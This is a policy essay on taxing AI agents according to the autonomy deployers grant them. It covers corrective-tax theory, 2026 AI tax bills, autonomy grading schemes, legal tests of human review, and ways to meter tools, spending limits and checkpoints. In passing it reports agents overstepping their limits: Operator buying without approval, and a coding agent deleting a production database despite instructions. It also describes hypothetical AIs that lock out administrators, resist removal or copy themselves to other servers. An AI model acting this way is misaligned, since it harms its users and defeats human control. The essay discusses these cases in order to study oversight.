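# Taxing AI Agents by the Autonomy They Are Granted

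## What would it mean to tax an AI agent's autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A company that uses an agent must decide how much the agent may do without a person's approval. Under a tax on autonomy, the company would pay more tax on an agent that can act freely than on one under close supervision. The aim would be to discourage companies from granting autonomy that makes people more likely to lose control of AI systems.

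When a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds, the company that trained the underlying model is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. The deployer decides what the agent may do, mostly through a handful of settings. It chooses the agent's tools, which might only let it read order records or might also let it write to the payment system, send emails and run code it has written. It sets a spending limit, say $50 a refund. It decides how often the agent must stop and wait for a person, perhaps after every refund or only after every thousandth; each such stop is an approval checkpoint. It also decides how many copies of the agent run at the same time, called concurrent instances. One copy may be enough in a quiet month, but the retailer may want 500 in the week after Christmas. If each copy can pay out $50 a refund, 500 copies can send $25,000 in the time one copy sends $50.

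A permission is an authorisation that lets an agent take a given kind of action. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call the resources within an agent's reach its affordances and use "permissions" for the authority to use them. For example, an agent connected to a payment system needs a permission to send $50 through it without asking anyone.

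Granted autonomy is what an agent is allowed to do without a person's approval, and exercised autonomy is what it does without approval. If the retailer raises the refund limit to $500 and the agent then makes 9,000 refunds, none above $80, it has exercised at most $80 of a $500 grant. Anyone worried about the agent going wrong will care about the $500 limit, because the agent could issue refunds up to that amount without approval, but the payment records show only refunds of $80 or less.

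### A tax that corrects a harm

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou set out an argument for taxing activities that hurt bystanders. Suppose a factory's chimney covers a town in soot, and the neighbours pay for the cleaning and the doctors. This harm is an external cost, meaning that it falls on people other than those who cause it. If each tonne of coal does $20 of damage, the owner will still burn a tonne that earns him $15, although he and the town together end up $5 worse off. A tax of $20 a tonne stops him from burning that tonne, but not one that earns him $60. This is called a corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax. The owner can still burn coal, but he has to count the town's costs when he decides which coal is worth burning.

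The tax base is the quantity the government taxes. For a tax meant to reduce soot, the ideal base would be soot itself. If inspectors cannot measure what leaves the chimney, the government can tax coal as a proxy, since its weight appears on invoices. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with the harm. Once chimney filters exist, the coal tax works less well, because a factory with a filter pays as much as one without a filter that burns the same amount of coal, so the tax gives factories no reason to buy filters.

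A tax on autonomy would use an agent's permissions as a proxy for its risk, which no instrument can measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, treats proxies as a central concern, because a bad one can tax harmful activity too little and harmless activity too much. It also says that the authorities must be able to verify the base of any corrective tax from records or reports, and that the taxpayer must be able to reduce it, since otherwise the tax changes nobody's behaviour. Permissions easily meet the second requirement, since a retailer can cut its agent's refund limit in an afternoon, but the first is much harder to meet.

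### Loss of control and who pays for it

That risk is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses a similar definition, and Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, it could cover an agent that cheats on a test. The International AI Safety Report has a narrower definition, under which there must be "no clear path to regaining control". This excludes almost everything that had happened by 2025.

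Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars. They used existing estimates for six of these and made their own rough calculations for the other six. They ranked the outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and from this they defined three degrees of loss of control.

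Deviation is the mildest of the three categories. An agent departs from what people want and does some damage, but people can stop it easily and at little expense. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, and a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. An AI system might lock administrators out of critical infrastructure and resist removal while hospitals and ports barely function. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, with human extinction as the main case. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

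Stix and colleagues separate deviation from loss of control proper at about $1.4 billion of damage. They took the threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation. They regard deviation as falling short of loss of control partly because no concrete scenario in the literature lies below the threshold. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who write disaster scenarios tend to choose severe ones. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold, so there are no cases near the threshold on either side. The ranking also contains less information than its two scales suggest, because the same dollar estimate stands in for both severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues present the boundaries as rough.

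The three names are still useful for thinking about a tax, because outsiders bear a different share of the cost at each degree. If the refund agent wrongly pays out $40,000, the retailer loses $40,000. That is a deviation with hardly any external cost, and the retailer needs no tax to make it careful. If the same agent has code execution and an open internet connection, it might damage the systems of suppliers, customers or strangers. If that damage reached $1.4 billion and the retailer were worth $50 million, more than 96% of the loss would stay with other people, even if a court held the retailer liable for all of it. In the strict case everyone bears the cost, including people in countries that had no say. Stix and colleagues note that such an event could begin in a single country and affect them all.

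Faivre and Cen state the same idea more generally. They list catastrophic risk, including both loss of control and severe misuse, among the external costs of AI. Developers collect the gains from building frontier models, while the rest of society and future generations bear a small risk of an enormous loss, and nothing makes developers account for that risk when they decide what to release or how far to scale up. Faivre and Cen add that the possibility of catastrophe imposes costs even if nothing ever happens, through fear and society's response to it. Expected damage is a better basis for a tax than fear, because fear can be much greater or smaller than the danger, and companies would end up paying for the public mood.

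The rate would also be hard to set because it would depend on expected damage, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that letting an agent run code unsupervised raised the yearly chance of a $1.4 billion disaster by one in a million. The external cost of that permission would be $1,400 a year. If the true increase were one in a hundred million, the cost would be $14, so a government could be right to tax this permission and still set the amount wrong by a factor of a hundred. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate likelihoods, and Faivre and Cen describe the probability and the expected harm as inherently speculative.

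### The AI taxes on offer in late 2026

Several plans to tax AI are before Congress. The one that comes closest to taxing the use of AI is a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of data, often fragments of words, that language models read and write, and developers commonly charge by the token. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would tax tokens and spend the money on jobs. According to the sponsors' announcement, Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or the revenue from their AI products, whichever is higher. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is at or below 5%, and increase when unemployment rises.

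The table compares this bill with four other plans. The details of the data-centre proposals come from Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, and those of the Kelly and Sanders bills come from Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

| Proposal (2026) | What it would tax | Who would owe it | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs, House bill, August | Token value or AI revenue, whichever gives the higher tax | Large AI companies | Public job creation |
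| Kelly, Senate bill, September | AI usage, measured by generated data; excess profits of AI firms; digital advertising revenue | The largest technology companies | Worker programmes, higher unemployment benefits |
| Salinas, House bill, August | Electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres above 1 megawatt | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
| Wyden, Senate draft, August | Gross receipts | Data-centre operators | Mainly aid to people whom AI displaces |
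| Sanders, Senate bill, June | Company stock, once, giving the government a 50% stake | AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales | A public wealth fund |

None of these taxes would rise if the retailer loosened its agent's permissions. If the retailer spends $10,000 a month on the refund agent's tokens, the developer would owe at least 3% of that revenue, or $300, whether the agent may pay out $50 or $5,000, and whether a person checks every refund or none. The supervised agent could even be taxed slightly more, since it may use extra tokens to explain each payment to the person who approves it. The bill would also usually tax the wrong company for this purpose. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), the tax falls on those who develop foundation models (large general-purpose models) or sell access to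 them. The deployer pays only when it uses an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, to cut its workforce costs.

Senator Mark Kelly's usage tax has the same flaw to a greater degree. Its unit is 10 kilobytes of binary data (Leahey, 2026), so a one-megabyte picture would count as 100 units, while an instruction to empty a bank account would fit within one.

The Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is a plan for dividing the gains from AI, although its formal purpose, an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity", sounds like a tax on danger. Its opening findings justify the tax by the public's right to share in wealth that came from humanity's books, songs and code.

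A wider search gives the same result. None of the 34 entries in Ramzanali's (2026) *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, mentions an agent's permissions or its autonomy. The catalogue covers ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation, and five general tax reforms that bear on AI. Its proposals include a water fee for data centres, a layoff tax and a levy on windfall profits. A few entries come close: a robot tax, which would fall on employers; a token tax, which would fall on AI companies and their business customers; and "AI personhood", which recalls an older debate over whether robots could be taxable persons. The robotaxi tax is perhaps the closest, since it singles out vehicles that operate without a human driver, but it covers only one kind of product and doesn't address the choice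 between a $50 limit and a $5,000 one.

Faivre and Cen's survey is organised by harm, so it was more likely to include a tax on permissions, but its sample tax bases are electricity, water, tokens, computing power and AI-related profits. They suggest once that a tax to fund regulators could be charged on "high-risk deployments", but they don't explain what would make a deployment high-risk. For catastrophic risk they propose taxes on excess profits rather than thresholds such as the amount of computation used in training, because companies can restructure to avoid a cutoff. They concede that a profit tax doesn't put a marginal price on any particular harm. Two equally profitable developers would owe the same tax even if one's customers supervised every agent and the other's supervised none.

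The gap exists because most people who write about AI taxes are trying to solve a different problem. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments can raise money once AI does much of the work that people now pay income tax on, and they set aside in a footnote the use of taxes against social harms and existential risks. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a Washington research group, lists pricing AI's specific harms as one of three broad uses of the taxing power, alongside fairer distribution and a public stake in AI companies. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers chose a tax before settling what they wanted it to achieve. The two economists doubt, as Leddy reports, that a specific tax on AI would do as much as its supporters hope, and tax experts of various persuasions told lawmakers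 to keep the tax code neutral between AI and other investments. Neutrality is reasonable advice for raising revenue, but it has less force against a corrective tax, which exists to favour one choice over another.

The case for taxing granted autonomy therefore has to combine several sources. The theory of external costs provides the motive. Faivre and Cen argue that loss of control is such a cost, but they attribute it to developers' decisions to release and scale up models and do not extend the argument to a deployer's choice of permissions. Stix and colleagues give a reason to look at permissions: researchers still disagree about which capabilities would lead to loss of control, but a company can already restrict what its agents may do. They want companies to do this directly, by allowing each agent only what its task requires, and they do not discuss taxes. One of their examples also shows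 that the autonomy an agent exercises can exceed what anyone meant to grant. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before buying anything, but it made a purchase without asking.

Even for the simpler taxes in the table, it is hard to decide what to count. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes an expert who asked, "What counts as one robot?" and then raised the same doubt about tokens. Autonomy is harder to count than tokens because nobody yet sells it by the unit, whereas tokens appear on invoices.

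## How can autonomy be defined precisely enough to tax?

A tax law would have to define autonomy before anyone could measure it. People use the word for at least four things: what a model can do, what its tools let it reach, what its deployer authorises it to do, and how much people are involved while the agent works. The retailer's refund agent may have a model good enough to run a whole returns department and a connection to the payment system that lets it send money, but the retailer authorises it to refund at most $50 at a time. A clerk may check every payment or none of them.

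The retailer can change any one of these without changing the others. It could switch to a stronger model and keep the clerk, or dismiss the clerk and keep the model. *ARC* (2026), a scheme for governing robots, treats confusing capability with permission as a category error. Being able to give patients their medication does not authorize a robot to do so in a clinic, and a robot that works alone in a warehouse may need supervision in a care home.

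How autonomy is defined determines who can lower the tax. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, describes autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance. That capacity comes mostly with the model, so the retailer could not lower a tax on it by tightening the refund limit. A tax meant to change how companies use agents has to be based on authority and human involvement, which together make up granted autonomy.

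An agent's authority should be measured by the limits its systems enforce. The retailer could write "never refund more than $50" in the agent's instructions, or it could set the payment system to reject anything larger. In *AI-GRACE*, a method for deciding how to deploy agents, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) advise organisations to enforce important prohibitions, wherever they can, in ways that don't depend on how the agent interprets them. Training alone did not stop Operator from buying without asking. If the payment system would accept a $10,000 refund from the agent, the agent's limit for tax purposes should be $10,000, whatever the retailer wrote in the instructions.

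### Five roles for the user

Much of the recent work on human involvement starts from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without its user's involvement. The paper separates this from agency, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has more autonomy and less agency than one that can browse the web and run code but often stops to ask its user what to do.

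To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues vary only the user's role. They imagine one frontier model on one computer, with the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code |
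| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and they divide the work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise; the user can pause it but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user only for high-stakes steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user watches and can shut it down in an emergency |

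One model therefore yields five quite different products, and a company can lower its agent's level without buying a weaker model.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides the choice further, treating autonomy as a variable that a company sets for each class of task, at the point where expected harm balances the cost of review. External costs distort this choice. Suppose checking a piece of agent-written code costs $5, and unchecked code does $1 of expected harm to the retailer and $10 to outsiders. The retailer will skip the check, although a check that caught the problems would prevent $11 of expected harm for $5.

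The five roles would need changes to work as a legal definition. Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. If the retailer had a second AI agent approve every refund, the refund agent would have an attentive approver even though no person took part. The definition also makes the wrong person the user, because the customer requests the refund but the clerk can refuse it.

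A log of approvals does not reveal an agent's level either. A level 1 agent waits for the user to agree to an action it proposes, and a level 4 agent does the same before a high-stakes step. The levels differ in who planned the work, which a tax inspector could not learn from the log. The levels also describe an agent's design, so an agent such as Operator, which Feng and colleagues place at level 2 as a close collaborator, may not act at its assigned level. Feng and colleagues want an outside body to certify autonomy, but a certificate can be no clearer than the definition it relies on.

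### Three grading schemes from 2026

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil grade each agent twice. Its capability level, from C1 to C5, is based on what it could do, from recognising patterns to running an entire operation. The capability level caps its Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, which is based on what the company lets it do.

- At A1 the agent does one small task when a person calls it.
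- At A2 it only gives advice.
- At A3 it carries out several steps under supervision, and each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage.
- At A4 people set the goal and the constraints but do not approve individual steps.
- At A5 the agent makes and carries out decisions within a policy that people have authorised.

The company chooses the level by asking whether the risk is acceptable. One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its capability is C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3 but runs at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

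Cuneo and colleagues use five levels of independence, from 0 to 4. The agent presents information at level 0, recommends at level 1, acts with a person's approval at level 2, acts alone on a defined class of actions at level 3, and coordinates broader tasks at level 4. They also require an "operating envelope" that specifies the permitted and prohibited actions, the accounts and tools the agent can access, the limits, the required approvals, the expiry date and the conditions for revoking the agent's authority. Where the level and the envelope differ, the envelope prevails, and they state that the level does not measure risk. In their worked example, a fictional bank's assistant reads a client's accounts freely but needs the client's approval for every payment, which puts it at level 2.

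Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, sets an agent's permissions separately from its independence. In his example, the owner of a trading agent lists what it may do, such as place orders but not withdraw cash, and sets numerical limits on order value, daily losses and the number of orders. The owner also picks a level of independence. An A0 agent only observes, A1 analyses and proposes, A2 acts after a person approves, A3 acts alone within its limits, and A4 can also pass authority to other agents. One sample rule requires a person's approval only for orders above $20,000.

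None of these works grades a refund agent, so the grades in the next table come from applying their definitions to four settings the retailer might choose.

| Retailer's setting | Feng and colleagues (1–5) | Zheng and colleagues (A1–A5) | Cuneo and colleagues (0–4) | Shajari (A0–A4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends refunds, clerk pays them | 1, 2 or 3 | A2 | 1 | A1 |
| Clerk approves every refund, agent pays it | 4 | A3 | 2 | A2 |
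| Agent pays up to $50 alone, clerk approves larger refunds | 4 | A3 | 3 (2 above $50) | A3 |
| Agent pays up to $5,000 alone, manager watches | 5 | A4 | 3 | A3 |

Suppose the retailer starts with a clerk who approves everything, then lets the agent pay small refunds on its own. The grade rises under the schemes of Shajari and of Cuneo and colleagues but stays the same under the other two. If the retailer then removes the clerk and raises the limit to $5,000, the grade rises only under the schemes of Feng and colleagues and of Zheng and colleagues. A tax based on any one of these schemes would leave one of the two steps untaxed.

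The dollar limit barely affects any of the grades. If the retailer raised the agent's solo limit from $50 to $5,000 and kept the clerk for anything larger, only the ExxonMobil grade might change, and only if someone judged the bigger refunds harder to reverse. Cuneo and colleagues and Shajari both record the limit, but separately from the level. The number of copies also has little effect on the grades. In Shajari's scheme, if the retailer's own software starts 500 copies, each is an A3 agent. If one agent starts the other 499 and passes them its authority, that agent is A4, although the copies together can send the same $25,000.

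A law that taxed "A3 agents" without defining the term would cover three different kinds of system. An A3 agent at ExxonMobil works under supervision, while Shajari's A3 agent acts alone within limits. In the robot scheme of *ARC*, an A3 machine can make errors of judgement over long periods with nobody watching.

### Words that would cause disputes

Several of the definitions depend on whether an action is "consequential". A $50 refund is trivial for the retailer, but 10,000 wrong ones cost $500,000, and no scheme sets the point at which refunds become consequential. "Reversible" is also hard to define. Zheng and colleagues treat a change to stored code as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible, but acknowledge that reversibility depends heavily on the application. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) puts payments in its top category of agency,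 among actions that are costly to undo. By that classification, the small refunds that the agent pays alone would no longer qualify for A3 as reversible actions. The retailer would reply that it can ask the customer for the money back, and that a $50 cap limits the damage.

A test of "acceptable risk" would be worse, because the taxpayer would apply it. Zheng and colleagues define the allowed level by how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume. That is reasonable within ExxonMobil, where nobody pays more for admitting to a higher level. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to give similar systems the same grade, but leave measuring how much reviewers vary to future work. Cuneo and colleagues say nobody has yet validated their method empirically. Shajari's software tests show that a trading prototype obeys its rules, but they don't measure whether two inspectors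 would assign it the same level.

The more durable terms are those a machine already has to apply, such as a dollar limit, a list of permitted actions or a maximum number of orders a day. A payment system cannot apply a word like "consequential", so somebody has to replace the word with a number.

Approvals can be equally exact. In the design that Cuneo and colleagues describe, an approval covers one payment from one account to one payee, with a fixed amount, currency and date, and any change requires a new approval. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the agent always stops, from escalations, where the agent decides that it needs help. Only checkpoints should reduce the tax, because an agent that has gone wrong may also misjudge when to ask for help.

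### How the law decides whether a person was involved

A checkpoint needs a person who does more than press a button, and judges and regulators have had to work out what that means. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions such as explicit consent.

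The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted the word "solely" in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score but kept its weightings secret, and said its partners made the actual decisions.

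According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the CJEU judges in the SCHUFA case noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the judgment, the German court that referred the case worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would not have the information to explain it. Responsibility could be split the same way with AI agents, since one company may run the agent while another company's clerk clicks "approve".

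For a tax, "almost all cases" would be a poor test by itself. Suppose the clerk approves 9,990 refunds out of 10,000. That rate could mean that the clerk approves refunds without checking them, or that the clerk checked each one and the agent was right 99.9% of the time.

California's rules on automated decisions instead set conditions for the human reviewer. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output without human involvement. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision. A retailer's clerk who approves 1,200 refunds in an eight-hour shift has 24 seconds for each. She may meet the conditions on knowledge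 and authority, but the retailer would have to argue that 24 seconds is enough to analyse an order. Under a tax on autonomy, nominal approvals would be an obvious way for a business to cut its bill.

The history of that definition shows the risk of lobbying. National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* describes a 2023 proposal that covered any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", and a later version that required the system to be a "key factor". One objector told the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) that even the later wording regulated human decisions, when the agency had power over only automated ones. After wide criticism, the agency narrowed the rules again in May 2025, and its board approved the final text on 24 July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*. A refund is probably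 too minor for these rules. If it were covered, an agent whose recommendations a competent clerk reviews and mostly follows would have fallen within the 2023 wording and probably the "key factor" version. It would fall outside the final version, which exempts decisions made with human involvement, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

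A tax law could copy the CPPA's choice to define a technology by what it does. The agency dropped the term "artificial intelligence" from its rules, and a commenter feared that companies would then call their systems AI to escape them. The CPPA answered that its definition covers any technology that does the job described. Lassiter and Bent find no standard definition of an AI agent. OpenAI's definition describes systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses models that direct their own processes. Taxing software that sends money or runs code without a person's approval would avoid most of the disputes that a tax on "AI agents" would start over the term's meaning.

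Article 22 and the California rules protect people from automated decisions about them, so both would need changes to suit a tax on loss-of-control risk. They could miss an agent that deletes a database or copies itself to another server, because it may decide nothing about any individual.

### Taxes on driverless vehicles

Legislators have already defined autonomy in tax bills for cars. Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to promote the safe integration of autonomous vehicles* (2017) defined an automated driving system as one able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human driver". The bill came back in the 2023–24 session with the same words. Its sponsors wanted a tax of at least 2.5 cents a mile to discourage empty cars from circling instead of parking, according to Business Insider's *Massachusetts might tax self-driving cars to prevent the rise of 'zombie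 cars'*. Because the definition includes the word "monitoring", it excludes a car that drives itself while a person has to watch the road.

Other taxes and proposals count miles or rides. The Drive's *Some U.S. States Consider Taxing Self-Driving Cars to Raise Cash* reports that Tennessee approved a tax of 1 cent a mile on self-driving cars. The Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, proposed that carmakers pay the same rate, but only when cars operate in autonomous mode. Fisher Phillips' *Rise of the Robot Tax* (2018) reports that California passed a law in 2018 letting San Francisco tax each ride in an automated vehicle. Legislative analysts had noted before then that the business to be taxed did not yet exist.

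These vehicle tax bases correspond to choices in a tax on agents. Miles driven in autonomous mode are like refunds that an agent pays without approval, since both measure exercised autonomy. A charge per ride misses what the vehicle does between rides. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, Waymo's robotaxis in commercial service in California carried a passenger only 54% of the time. Similarly, a charge per refund would miss the unused part of the agent's limit. None of the vehicle taxes tries to cover unused permissions.

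The higher the tax rate, the more precise the definition has to be. At 1 cent a mile, a car that drives 10,000 miles a year owes $100, and hardly anyone would go to court over the meaning of "monitoring". The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wants a British charge that reflects congestion, and *Bör AI beskattas när den ersätter människor* (Andersen, 2026; Swedish for "Should AI be taxed when it replaces people") puts it at about 88 pence a mile. The same car would then owe £8,800, enough to make it worth hiring lawyers to dispute whether a remote employee watching twenty screens counts as a monitor.

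Autonomy is also easier to define for cars, because driving is one task and an inspector can see whether anyone is in the driver's seat. The refund agent reads records, writes emails and sends money, and a person may supervise only the payments. The vehicle taxes show that a legislature can define driving without a human. But they are meant to reduce congestion or replace lost fuel-tax revenue, so they offer no evidence that such a definition corresponds to danger.

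A workable definition would measure granted autonomy separately for each kind of action, as the most an agent can do, within limits that the surrounding systems enforce, before it reaches a checkpoint where a person who understands the action and can refuse it must approve. This definition combines the enforced limits from Cuneo and colleagues, the fixed checkpoint from Safin and Balta, and California's test of the reviewer. No statute contains it. For refunds, granted autonomy would be $0 if a competent clerk must approve every payment, $50 if the clerk reviews only payments above that amount, and $10,000 if only a written instruction restrains the agent.

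### Levels or a continuous measure

A law could sort such limits into levels or tax them on a continuous scale. Levels have a long record. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five user roles, traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea machines. It cites the levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering standards body, as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. Levels are also easy to explain, since an official can describe five of them on one page.

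A tax based on levels creates problems at the boundaries between them. Suppose a law charges nothing at level 2 of Cuneo and colleagues' scale and $1,000 a year at level 3. Letting the agent pay a $1 refund on its own would cost the retailer $1,000, but raising the limit from $1 to $5,000 would add no tax. Retailers would cluster just below level 3, and those that crossed into it would have no tax reason to keep the limit low. A dispute over the word "consequential" would determine whether a retailer owed the full $1,000.

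Under a continuous charge of 20 cents a year for each dollar of the limit, a $50 limit would cost $10 a year and a $5,000 limit would cost $1,000. Any increase in the limit would raise the tax, and a dispute over whether the true limit was $48 or $50 would affect only 40 cents of tax a year.

A continuous charge is simple when there is only one limit. For grants of authority with several limits, Shajari calls grant A no more permissive than grant B, written A ⪯ B, if A allows no more than B in any dimension. Every request allowed under A is then also allowed under B. No tax on granted autonomy should be higher for A than for B.

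Autonomy levels don't always rise with what an agent can do. At ExxonMobil, an agent that pays a refund when a clerk tells it to could count as A1, while an agent that only recommends refunds is A2. A tax that rose with the level would be higher for the agent that can't pay refunds.

Shajari's order also leaves many pairs of agents unranked. For example, one agent might be allowed to refund up to $500 but run no code, while another can refund only $50 but run any code it writes. Neither agent has all of the other's permissions, so neither counts as more autonomous under the definition. To tax both on one scale, a legislature would have to decide what refund limit is equivalent to permission to run code. To do that, it would need evidence about what each permission has led to.

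## How would permissions be turned into a tax bill?

To calculate the tax, a government would have to measure an agent's permissions, combine the measurements into one number and multiply that number by a dollar rate. No bill before Congress does this, so the units and formulas here are hypothetical, though parts of them come from methods that companies can use to rank the risk of their own agents.

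Most of a deployer's decisions concern which tools the agent can use, how much money it can spend, how long it can work before a person must approve something, and how many copies run at once.

### Tools and code execution

The tax would give each tool a score that rises with the damage the tool can do. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose such a score for financial institutions. A tool that reads the company's own data adds 0.5 points, and one that reads from an outside service adds 1. A tool that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that takes irreversible actions, such as wire transfers, adds 5. They score every tool available to the agent, whether or not the agent uses it, so the total measures granted autonomy.

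Adding up the points gives odd results. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated bank, an indexer with 60 read-only tools gets 30 points, while an agent whose only tool sends wire transfers gets 5. They address this by capping the total at 20 and giving it a limited weight in the final score. The cap is sensible for ranking agents but awkward in a tax, because four irreversible tools reach it and a fifth would add nothing to the bill.

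A tax could instead score each agent by its most dangerous tool, which would put the indexer at 0.5, but this would miss dangerous combinations of tools. OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor. The email tool and read access to the database each look harmless alone.

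Code execution is harder to score than any single tool, because an agent that can run any code can do things that no list of permissions would cover. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, put code execution at the top of their scale of possible actions and also score where the code runs. AutoGen, the open-source agent software they studied, runs code by default in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer. This stops the agent from altering the machine but leaves it connected to the internet. An agent that runs code with no network access should therefore score much lower than one that can reach the company's live systems.

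The natural place to measure tools is the harness, because it holds the agent's list of tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) prepared for the Australian government, describes the harness as the software around the model that turns its outputs into actions. An inspector would also need the access limits that the company's other systems enforce.

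People disagree about what an agent can do even when they can read its code. In Cihon and colleagues' pilot, three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications by reading their code. Their agreement was 0.65 on how far a person stays involved but only 0.30 on which actions the agent can take, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Custom tools added by developers make the code harder to interpret. The sample is small, but it suggests that companies would dispute the score for actions more than any other part of the bill.

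### Money

The obvious measure of financial authority is how many dollars an agent can spend in a day without approval. A limit on each payment is not enough, because small refunds add up.

An agent's permissions could be measured through the payment system or from the signed documents that some agents now carry. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is a technical standard for purchases by agents that uses such documents, called mandates. According to Eco, which sells payment services, a mandate can contain a budget, a list of allowed payees, and ranges of amounts and dates. The user signs the mandate, the agent signs each purchase with its own key, and the parties to the payment check the purchase against the mandate. A tax form could use the budget stated in the mandate.

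A larger budget lets an agent lose more before anyone steps in, but the deployer would bear much of that loss, as it does when an agent wrongly pays refunds. Spending harms outsiders when the money belongs to someone else, or when the agent spends it on things that make the agent harder to stop, such as rented servers. Permission to spend a thousand dollars should therefore add fewer points than the size of the possible loss suggests.

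### Time between checkpoints

The unit here is the longest time an agent can act before it must stop for a person. It can again be measured in the harness, because approval checkpoints are often settings in that software. Longer gaps between checkpoints plausibly raise expected harm because errors build on one another before anyone can intervene.

Companies already meter agents by time. Since August 2026, Alibaba Cloud has charged CNY 0.5 for each hour a hosted agent runs. According to Finout's *Anthropic Just Launched Managed Agents*, Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour for its service and does not charge for time the agent spends waiting for a person. In Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, the software company Atlassian says the service also handles permissions, so one supplier could hold most of the records a tax would need.

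The billing clock measures total running time, but the tax depends on the time between approvals. An agent that works for 24 hours costs $1.92 in running time whether it gets an approval every hour or none at all. The tax would be based on a gap of one hour in the first case and 24 hours in the second, so the government would need the time of each approval as well as the total running time.

It would also have to ignore approval by silence, so that an unanswered request leaves the clock running. At the second step of Narayanan and Nagaraj's five-step autonomy scale, an agent goes ahead after a timeout if nobody objects. AutoGen's "always" setting makes an agent ask a person after every step, but the agent may still continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply.

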